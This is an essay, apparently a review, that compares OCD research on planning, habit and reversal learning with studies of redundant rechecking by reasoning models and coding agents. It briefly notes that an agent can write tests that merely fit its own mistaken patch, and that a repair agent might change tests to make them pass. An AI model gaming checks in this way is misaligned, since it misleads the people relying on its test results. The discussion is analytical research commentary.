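Patients with OCD have done poorly on the two-step task, a test of planning. Reinforcement learning distinguishes model-based control, which means choosing actions by working out where each is likely to lead, from model-free control, which means repeating whatever was rewarded. In the version of the task used in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* (Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues, 2016), choosing the left of two pictures leads to a blue stage 70% of the time and otherwise to an orange one, and these odds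 are reversed for the right picture. The participant then makes a second choice that may win 25 cents, with chances of winning that drift over 200 trials.

A model-based player values the left picture as

Q(left) = 0.7 × V(blue) + 0.3 × V(orange)

where V is the value of the best choice at that stage. Suppose both stages are worth 0.5. The player picks left, happens to reach orange and wins, which raises the value of orange to 0.6. The left picture is now worth 0.53 and the right one 0.57, so the player should switch. A model-free player would pick left again, because it has just paid.

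Gillan and colleagues measured planning, or model-based control, by how differently a win affected the next choice after a common move between stages and after a rare one. They recruited 548 people online, and then another 1,413, who also filled in questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms. In the first group, model-based control was 14% lower for each standard deviation increase in OCD symptoms, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The larger group confirmed the link and showed similar links with eating disorders, alcohol addiction and impulsivity, but not with depression or anxiety.

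Since many symptoms occur together, the researchers grouped all 209 questionnaire items into three dimensions. One combined compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts, and each standard deviation increase in people's scores on it was associated with 17% less model-based control. Higher scores on the other two, anxious depression and social withdrawal, were not associated with such a deficit.

In a sample of this size, the reported test statistic corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.11, so the link is weaker than the 17% figure suggests. Compulsive symptoms account for only about 1% of the differences in measured planning. Older people also planned less but reported fewer symptoms, so weak planning cannot be enough to cause compulsions.

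The study did not find stronger habits either. Model-free learning was unrelated to symptoms, although Gillan and colleagues note that it is a poor measure of slowly formed habits. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* argues that weak planning may leave more of behaviour to habit. This is plausible, and it would mean that patients' habits need not be unusually strong. Researchers have to measure habits directly to find out whether they are.

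### A month of practice on a phone

One experiment used a phone app to test whether people with OCD form habits more readily. For a month, 32 patients and 33 healthy volunteers practised two sequences of six finger movements every day. If patients do form habits more readily, their movements should have become automatic sooner. Patients practised more than the minimum and more than the volunteers did, but their timing took longer to become consistent, roughly 190 to 200 repetitions compared with 140 to 160. Both groups ended at about the same level.

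The researchers then offered alternatives to the practised sequences. When another sequence paid more, both groups switched to it. When both options paid the same and the alternative was any three key presses, patients chose their practised six-move sequence more often than the volunteers did (p = 0.04). This result, from one of four conditions, is the main evidence that patients prefer familiar actions. In a separate test without pay, the groups did not differ, and both preferred the three presses to the practised sequence. The experiment had no standard devaluation test, so the sequences may have been skills that people could use or drop at will.

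Even the standard tests may miss habits in people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which volunteers spent three days practising a key press that earned a reward. When pressing began to make the reward less likely, they cut back as much as people with less practice. Some patients with OCD have failed such a test after brief training, but this is therefore weak evidence that their habits are unusually strong.

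Habit theory has somewhat better support outside the laboratory. *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* collected people's reports of their compulsions in everyday life, and found that compulsivity was related to urges far more than to obsessions or anxiety. This counts against the idea that people perform compulsions mainly to relieve anxiety. But an urge to act is close to what many psychiatrists mean by a compulsion, so a strong link is not surprising.

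### Switching too soon

A person who acts mostly from habit should be slow to adapt when the rewards change. Reversal tasks test this by rewarding one choice more often than another and then swapping them. In *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility*, Kanen, Ersche and colleagues (2019) analysed a task in which 19 patients with OCD, 18 people addicted to stimulants and 19 healthy volunteers chose between pictures, with up to 18 reversals. The best-fitting model scored each picture on its past rewards and added a bonus, called stickiness, to the last one chosen. If two pictures have equal reward scores, a stickiness of 1 gives a 73% chance of repeating the last choice, compared with 50% for a stickiness of 0.

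People addicted to stimulants had higher stickiness than the healthy volunteers, while patients with OCD had lower stickiness. The patients with OCD also learnt more from unrewarded choices. Both disorders involve compulsive behaviour, so a general tendency to repeat choices cannot explain it in both.

Apergis-Schoute, van der Flier and colleagues (2023), in *Perseveration and Shifting in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, also found that patients switched too readily. They tested 49 patients, 21 of them unmedicated, and 43 healthy volunteers. One choice was correct 80% of the time for 40 trials, and then the other was. Between reversals, it is best to ignore an occasional miss, because somebody who switches after every miss is right only 68% of the time. Patients abandoned the better choice after a misleading miss more often than the volunteers did, although unmedicated patients did so only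 after the reversal.

The same patients also did a task with fixed rules, where some of them had the opposite problem. The colour of a frame told them which hand to use, and the rule reversed three times. When mistakes lost money, unmedicated patients made more errors than volunteers because they kept following the original rule after it had changed. They had no such trouble at the second reversal, which brought the original rule back. Medicated patients did about as well as the volunteers.

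Apergis-Schoute and colleagues suggest that serotonin drugs had corrected this inflexibility, but they did not assign the medication, so medicated and unmedicated patients may have differed in other ways. They also link clinging to an old rule with severe symptoms, but they found this link only among medicated patients, who as a group were not inflexible.

### Habit, doubt or unequal credit

These findings bear on three explanations of compulsion. The first is habit theory. The second is doubt, which includes distrust of one's own actions and the sense that the world may change at any moment. The third is unequal credit, in which people remember too few of the actions that led to a bad outcome. The table shows how well each explanation fits the findings.

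| Finding | Habit | Doubt | Unequal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients look more in the basic game | Poor fit, since they had barely practised | Good fit | Possible |
| Patients do not look more when losses begin | Good fit | Poor fit, unless they already had enough information | No clear prediction |
| Compulsive symptoms go with weaker planning | Good fit | No clear prediction | Not explained by unequal traces alone |
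| Patients' movements become automatic no sooner | Poor fit | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Patients switch after misleading misses | Poor fit | Good fit | No clear prediction |
| Unmedicated patients cling to a fixed rule under punishment | Good fit | Fits some versions | No clear prediction |

The doubt explanation has the best support in tasks where the right answer keeps changing. People who think the active side may have switched again have a reason to double-check, and those who take a single miss as a sign of change have a reason to switch sides. Habit theory does better in familiar situations with fixed rules, where most everyday compulsions occur.

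Unequal credit could explain the extra looking if a look gets credit for the coin that eventually follows but little blame for the unrewarded presses in between. However, all but one of the patients in that experiment took serotonin drugs, and the imbalance was smaller in patients on higher doses in the experiment behind the trace model. None of these tasks delayed the outcomes, so they test the explanation poorly. A better test would be a version of the observing task in which losses arrived several presses late.

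Some results fit none of the three explanations. In the observing task, patients used what they saw to avoid the inactive side, even when pressing it lost them nothing, yet they did not press the active side more than the volunteers did. In the phone experiment, patients chose the practised sequence more often than the volunteers did when an easier one paid the same. But they switched when another sequence paid more, and in the test without pay they preferred the easier option, as the volunteers did. If the sequence were a habit, higher pay or an easier option should not have changed their choice so readily. Doubt doesn't explain the extra choices either, because any three presses would have worked, so there was nothing to get wrong.

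## Redundant checking by reasoning models and coding agents

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Much of this working consists of rechecks, steps in which the model verifies a result it already has. A recheck is corrective if it finds and fixes an error, and confirmatory if nothing changes. Most rechecks are confirmatory, so several research groups call them redundant and have built ways to stop them.

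Most of a model's rechecks change nothing, but that alone does not make them redundant, because a recheck, unlike a rat's press for a light that is already on, usually could reveal an error.

### How often a recheck finds an error

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, collected the written reasoning of four models on four sets of mathematics problems and split it into steps at the line breaks. GPT-5 then picked out the steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning, which often made up a third or more of the total. It separated rechecks from changes of approach, and judged that between 85 and 95% of the rechecks had not exposed a mistake.

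A human expert labelled 1,000 of the same kind of steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7%. Most of the disagreements were steps that GPT-5 had declined to classify. The expert counted 482 rechecks, of which 54, or 11%, were corrective. The labelling is therefore fairly reliable, but two details make the rechecks look less useful than they may be:

- GPT-5's instructions put a recheck that missed a real error in the same category as one that confirmed a correct result. A missed error calls for a better check, not for fewer checks.
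- A single check can run over several steps, and perhaps only one of them exposes the error. When Long and colleagues later had GPT-5 label whole stretches of checking, on a different set of problems, about 30% had found or corrected an error.

All four models reflected most on MATH-500, although its problems are easier than those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). If the models checked where they were most likely to be wrong, they would probably have reflected more on the AIME problems.

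Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked only at what models write after they first reach a complete answer. They tested eight models of 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of problems. More than 90% of the later passages left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The passages made up 16.8 to 47.8% of tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Here too, models wrote more after their first answer when the problems were easier.

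In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the term "answer-stable tail" for the text that comes after the final answer first appears. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the tail made up about 40% of the working when the answer was right and 42.5% when it was wrong. These figures partly reflect hindsight, because the tail is measured from the answer the model ended up giving, and that answer could still change when the model began checking it. More informatively, the model's first answer on MATH-500 matched its final one in 95.78% of cases, whatever the difficulty of the problem.

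The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for the much stronger models now in use.

### What happens when models skip their rechecks

Long and colleagues also ran something close to a withholding test. A small classifier watched for sentences that begin a recheck. Whenever it found one, the program inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking and that it should move on. In a second version, the program was more selective:

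1. It compared the passage with 10,000 earlier rechecks whose outcomes GPT-5 had labelled.
2. It retrieved the 30 most similar ones.
3. It stopped the new recheck only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary.

The table shows the averages over five sets of problems. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved, all rechecks stopped | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved, selective version | Change in accuracy |
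|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | −1.4 | 8.6% | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0% | −2.5 | 7.8% | −0.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 12.7% | −1.7 | 8.9% | +0.6 |

Long and colleagues claim savings of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained. The 20.3% comes from stopping every recheck in Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Stopping only selected rechecks saved at most 16.8%.

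Stopping every recheck lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and problem set. Rechecks as a whole therefore help models get the right answer, so they are not superstitious in that respect. The inserted sentence may have caused some of the drop, since it describes a possibly wrong result as fine. The small gains from stopping rechecks selectively could be due to chance. The largest gain for Qwen3-8B, 3.1 points on one competition, was five more right answers in 160 attempts.

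The losses are still small, given that 11% of the checks correct an error. In a solution with 20 rechecks, about two would correct something. If the right final answer depended on each correction, a model without rechecks would hardly ever be right. Most of the errors must therefore be ones that the model would have corrected later anyway, or that did not affect the answer. The share of rechecks that correct an error can therefore overstate the value of checking, and the share that only confirm earlier work can understate it.

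Stopping a model at its first complete answer does more harm. When Kang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, it used 29.9% fewer tokens but lost 3.8 points of accuracy. They then trained a second small model to predict from the question alone whether reflection would help. When this model decided whether to allow two more candidate answers, Qwen3-8B used 24.5% fewer tokens and lost 2.9 points.

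### When a confirmatory check still pays

A check can also do harm, by talking the model out of a right answer. Jiang, Dong and colleagues, in *FoE*, report that the alternative solutions a model tries after its first can be detrimental. Let w be the chance that a check turns a wrong answer into a right one, h the chance that it does the reverse, V the value of a right answer, and c the cost of the check. As with the handwashing agent, the check is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

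(w − h) × V > c

Suppose a model's answers are wrong 10% of the time. A recheck fixes 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 0.5% of the right ones, so w is 0.03 and h is 0.0045. More than 96% of these rechecks change nothing. If each costs 1 cent, a recheck is still worth making if a right answer is worth more than about 39 cents. That would justify rechecking a medical calculation or a change to a bank's software, but not a practice question worth 10 cents.

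If a second recheck fixes only 10% of the errors that the first one missed, because the same model tends to overlook the same things, the net gain in accuracy is about 0.3 points. A right answer then has to be worth more than $3.50 to justify the cost of the second recheck.

In Long and colleagues' experiments, stopping all rechecks saved Qwen3-8B 1,290 tokens per problem but lost it 1.39 right answers per hundred problems, so each extra right answer took about 93,000 tokens of checking. The other two models used about 77,000 and 38,000. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, even 93,000 tokens cost only about 9 cents. On the price of computing alone, these rechecks were worth making for anyone who cared much about the answers. They were still a poor choice if another method, such as solving each problem several times and taking the most common answer, would have produced more right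 answers for the same number of tokens.

Redundant checking uses up tokens, and it can also stop a model from submitting an answer it has already got right. Chang and colleagues gave their small model a limit of 8,192 tokens, and it often ran out before it had finished its working. In 23.2% of these cases, averaged over four sets of problems, the working already contained the right answer, but the model went on for so long afterwards that it never submitted it. Such checking comes close to the working definition of compulsion.

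### Coding agents that write their own tests

Coding agents check their work by running tests, and many write new ones. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its change to the code passes tests the agent has not seen. The study's six models all ran in the same simple program, whose instructions recommend testing edge cases but leave the details to the model.

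| Model | Tasks in which it wrote test files | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

An agent can do well while hardly ever writing a test file, as GPT-5.2 did. But we can't work out from the table what the tests contribute, because the models differ in many other ways. A weaker model might need its tests more and still solve fewer tasks. Comparing solved and failed tasks within a model has a similar flaw. Agents ran their new tests 6.45 times on average in tasks they failed and 4.82 times in tasks they solved, probably because hard tasks need more testing.

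Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions, telling two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none. They then compared each model under the original and changed instructions on the same 500 tasks.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks with new test files | Tasks solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4% → 95.6% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
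| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0% → 97.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 97.6% → 30.2% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 88.4% → 14.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

This is much better evidence, because the model's skill and task difficulty stay the same while the amount of test writing changes a lot. None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant, and Gemini's change in tokens could also be due to chance.

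The tests may still have been useful. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the instruction may have made it solve as many as 32 fewer tasks. Both models that wrote fewer tests also solved fewer tasks. Among the tasks in which DeepSeek stopped writing tests, 49 went from solved to unsolved and 28 went the other way, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in fifty. However, this comparison is biased against the new instruction. DeepSeek's original runs with tests had succeeded more often than those without, so selecting them may also have favoured lucky runs.

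The comparison has other weaknesses, most of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each instruction once per task, and agents vary from run to run. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same only because 27 newly solved tasks offset 27 that it no longer solved. Three of the four models used slightly different versions of the program in the two conditions. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code without saving it to a file, so the experiment measured the value of new test files, not of checking in general.

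If Kimi's loss of 13 tasks was a real effect, its test writing had used about 12.6 million input tokens for each extra task solved, twelve times the average it used per solved task. A company might reasonably pay for that many tokens to fix an important fault, but not a trivial one.

### Printed values, repeated runs and weak tests

Some of the test files served more to display values than to test the code. A test usually contains assertions, which stop the program with an error if a result differs from what the programmer expected. All five models that wrote enough files to analyse used more statements that print a value than assertions. In the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and 5 assertions. Between 70 and 78% of the print statements showed something like a function's result or an intermediate value.

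Programmers print values to find out what a program does, often before they know what it should do. An agent that does the same is gathering information for its next edit, so the file it writes may be useful even if it never exposes an error in a finished patch. Chen and colleagues counted the print statements but did not trace whether the printed values changed the agents' edits, so their usefulness is unknown.

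Running the same test again on unchanged code is easier to call redundant. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, studied 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents repeated an identical test without first making a new patch in 49.67% to 83% of tasks, depending on the model and the program around it. The repeats accounted for at most 5.39% of a task's cost.

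Even these repeats were not all attempts at reassurance. Hu and colleagues found three common causes:

- The agent did not know how to run the project's tests. In one task, Claude Code ran a test eight times in the same way and kept getting the same error about a missing module.
- The output was cut off or unclear, so the agent ran the test again to read it.
- The agent was stuck, and went over the same diagnosis and the same tests although it already had enough information.

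Only the last of these resembles compulsive checking. Repeating a run can be worthwhile if the agent missed the output the first time, though saving the output to a file would be more efficient.

A test may also pass because it is too weak to detect a fault. *ExecCritic* (2026) points out that passing a check establishes only that the patch satisfies what the check asserts. If an agent misunderstands the problem, it can build the same mistake into both the patch and the test, and the test will then pass however often the agent runs it. *ExecCritic* addresses this by training one agent to write tests without seeing the patch and another to repair the code. The tests stay fixed while the second agent revises its patch, so it cannot change them to fit the patch.

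### Where the habit comes from

Chen and colleagues' experiment showed that instructions affect how much agents check. Some developers ask for a lot of checking. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a prompt that has an agent audit its own patch up to three times and lets it conclude that the patch is fine only after trying to break it in several ways. But GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote test files and Kimi nearly always did, even though both had the same instructions. That difference must come mainly from how the companies built and trained the models.

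Models can also learn redundant checking by imitation. Kang and colleagues took solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the right answer many times, and made six versions, cutting the solutions off after the first through sixth statements of the answer. They fine-tuned two other models on each version, using the same total amount of text. Models trained on the longest version wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem than those trained on the shortest.

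Kang and colleagues also varied the share of training solutions that contained a corrective passage, from none to all. The models wrote about as much in each case, and were no better at fixing a wrong answer when every example included a correction. They seem to have learnt to write checks without learning to correct errors. Even so, training on the longest solutions raised accuracy by about 4 points, nearly all of it through better first answers. The researchers suggest that the repeated passages expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which would make them useful as training data even though they are nearly useless to the model that writes them.

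Those models imitated other models, so the experiment does not show where the habit began. Human writers also check their sums on paper, and according to Long and colleagues, pretrained models reflect only occasionally and reinforcement learning makes them do it more often. Human text is therefore a plausible origin, but this is conjecture.

Rewards can strengthen checking directly. *PAPO* (2026) compares a model rewarded only for its final answers with one whose reasoning was also scored. Solutions that included a check got higher scores. On olympiad problems that both models solved, the model with scored reasoning explicitly checked its answer in 47.7% of cases, compared with 22.7% for the other. The checks in these solutions could not have improved the outcome much, but they earned reward, so they were not superstitious with respect to reward. Other developers train checking on purpose.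 The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phase of reinforcement learning in which the model judges its own solutions, because even models that solve problems well often struggle to tell whether their solutions are correct.

The most commonly suspected cause of redundant checking is a reward that depends only on the final answer. Such a reward doesn't penalize length, so any check that makes a right answer even slightly more likely raises the expected reward, however long the check is. Checking a great deal is therefore a good policy under that reward, and is excessive only when someone has to pay for the tokens. The same reasoning might explain the extra checking on easy problems. If all of a model's sampled answers to a question are right, GRPO does not discourage the longer ones, just as it did not discourage needless searches. The model would then keep checking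 on easy problems because checking helps on hard ones.

This explains why training might tolerate the habit, but the evidence that training creates it is weaker. In *PAPO*, the model rewarded only for final answers checked less than the model it was compared with. Such a reward also doesn't reliably teach a model to check well. According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), models trained on answers that a program can verify got better at judging their own solutions from the final answer, but their ability to judge the full reasoning could get worse.

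The problem itself may also trigger the checking. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model forms a guess about the answer as soon as it reads the question, and reflects excessively when its reasoning leads to a different answer. The guess need not appear in the text. This would resemble the doubt that drives the handwashing agent, except that the doubt comes from a conflict between two answers rather than distrust of an action. The proposal could explain which problems set off long bouts of checking, but not where the tendency to respond this way came from.

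### Putting a price on checks

If free tokens are the problem, the obvious remedy is to charge for them. A simple charge on length also discourages the working that leads to the answer, so Chang and colleagues charged only for the tail. Their reward is

R = 1 − βL if the final answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

Here L is the number of tokens between the first appearance of the final answer and the end of the working. They used 0.0002 and 0.0005 for β. With β at 0.0002, a right answer followed by 1,400 tokens of checking, about the average before training, earns a reward of 0.72.

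A check that corrects the answer is not penalised, because the tail starts only where the final answer first appears. The model cannot identify these checks in advance, but it can learn how often checks succeed. At the lower value of β, a check of 100 tokens reduces the reward for a right answer by 0.02, while correcting a wrong answer raises the reward from 0 to nearly 1. The check therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 2% chance of correcting the answer. At the higher value, the threshold is about 5%.

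After training with the lower value, the small model wrote 52.8% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy over five sets of problems rose by about 7 points. A larger model trained with the higher value wrote 56.7% fewer tokens and gained about 6 points. Much of the gain probably came from finishing within the limit of 8,192 tokens, so it does not mean that the checks had been misleading the models. Before the training, the small model reached the limit in 73% of its attempts at AIME problems from 2024 and in only 7% of those at MATH-500. Its accuracy then rose by 9.8 points on the AIME problems and fell by 0.4 on MATH-500, where its answers became half as long. Some of the gain may also have come from extra practice, since the training rewarded right answers too. Testing the same models with a much higher limit would show how much the lost checks had helped their accuracy.

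GRPO would have made the penalty less effective, because it ignores the penalty's size when all the answers in a group are right, as happens when searches are needless. Chang and colleagues used a variant called DAPO, which learns only from groups that mix right and wrong answers.

Developers can also limit checks without retraining the model. In *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, Huang, Lin and colleagues use the model's certainty to decide when to suppress reflection. Hu and colleagues told agents to rerun a test only if the code had changed or new evidence justified it, and gave similar advice about other kinds of waste. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same simple program that Chen and colleagues used, repeated tests fell by 39% and total cost by 42%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed. Much of the saving came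 from the other advice. In Claude Code, on a harder set of tasks, repeated tests rose by 46%, although they had been rare to begin with.

For coding agents, the timing of a check seems to matter more than the number of checks. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposed several possible next actions and picked the best. Doing this at every step solved 76.0% of tasks at 2.32 times the usual cost. Doing it only when the agent was finishing up, at about 4% of steps, solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. Spacing the comparisons evenly through the run worked less well. The agent was comparing possible actions rather than rechecking finished work, but timing should matter for both, because an agent about to submit a patch has no later step at which it might notice a mistake.
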